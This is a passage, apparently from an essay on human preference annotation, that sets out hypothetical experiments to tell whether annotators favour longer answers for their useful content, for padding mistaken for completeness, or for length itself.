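A developer could run all three tests on annotators. Suppose they choose the longer answer 64% of the time when its extra text is informative, 58% when it is padding, and 52% when the screen marks the padding. The first six-point drop would measure how much of the preference depended on useful content, and the second how much depended on mistaking length for completeness. The remaining two points above an even split would suggest that length attracted annotators even when they knew it added nothing. Those two points could understate the attraction, because an annotator who follows the maxim of quantity should choose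 the shorter answer once they know the rest is padding.

If the developer marks the padding, annotators may infer that they are meant to penalise it. The developer could instead ask them, before they choose, whether each paragraph adds anything new, and ask the same question of people who compare unpadded answers.

In the test with different readers, annotators could compare the same two answers about the deposit twice, once where the asker is a tenant who has never made a claim, and once where the asker is a housing adviser who already knows the procedure and wants only the name of the right court or tribunal. If annotators chose the page-long answer for the tenant and the one-line answer for the adviser, they would be applying a standard.
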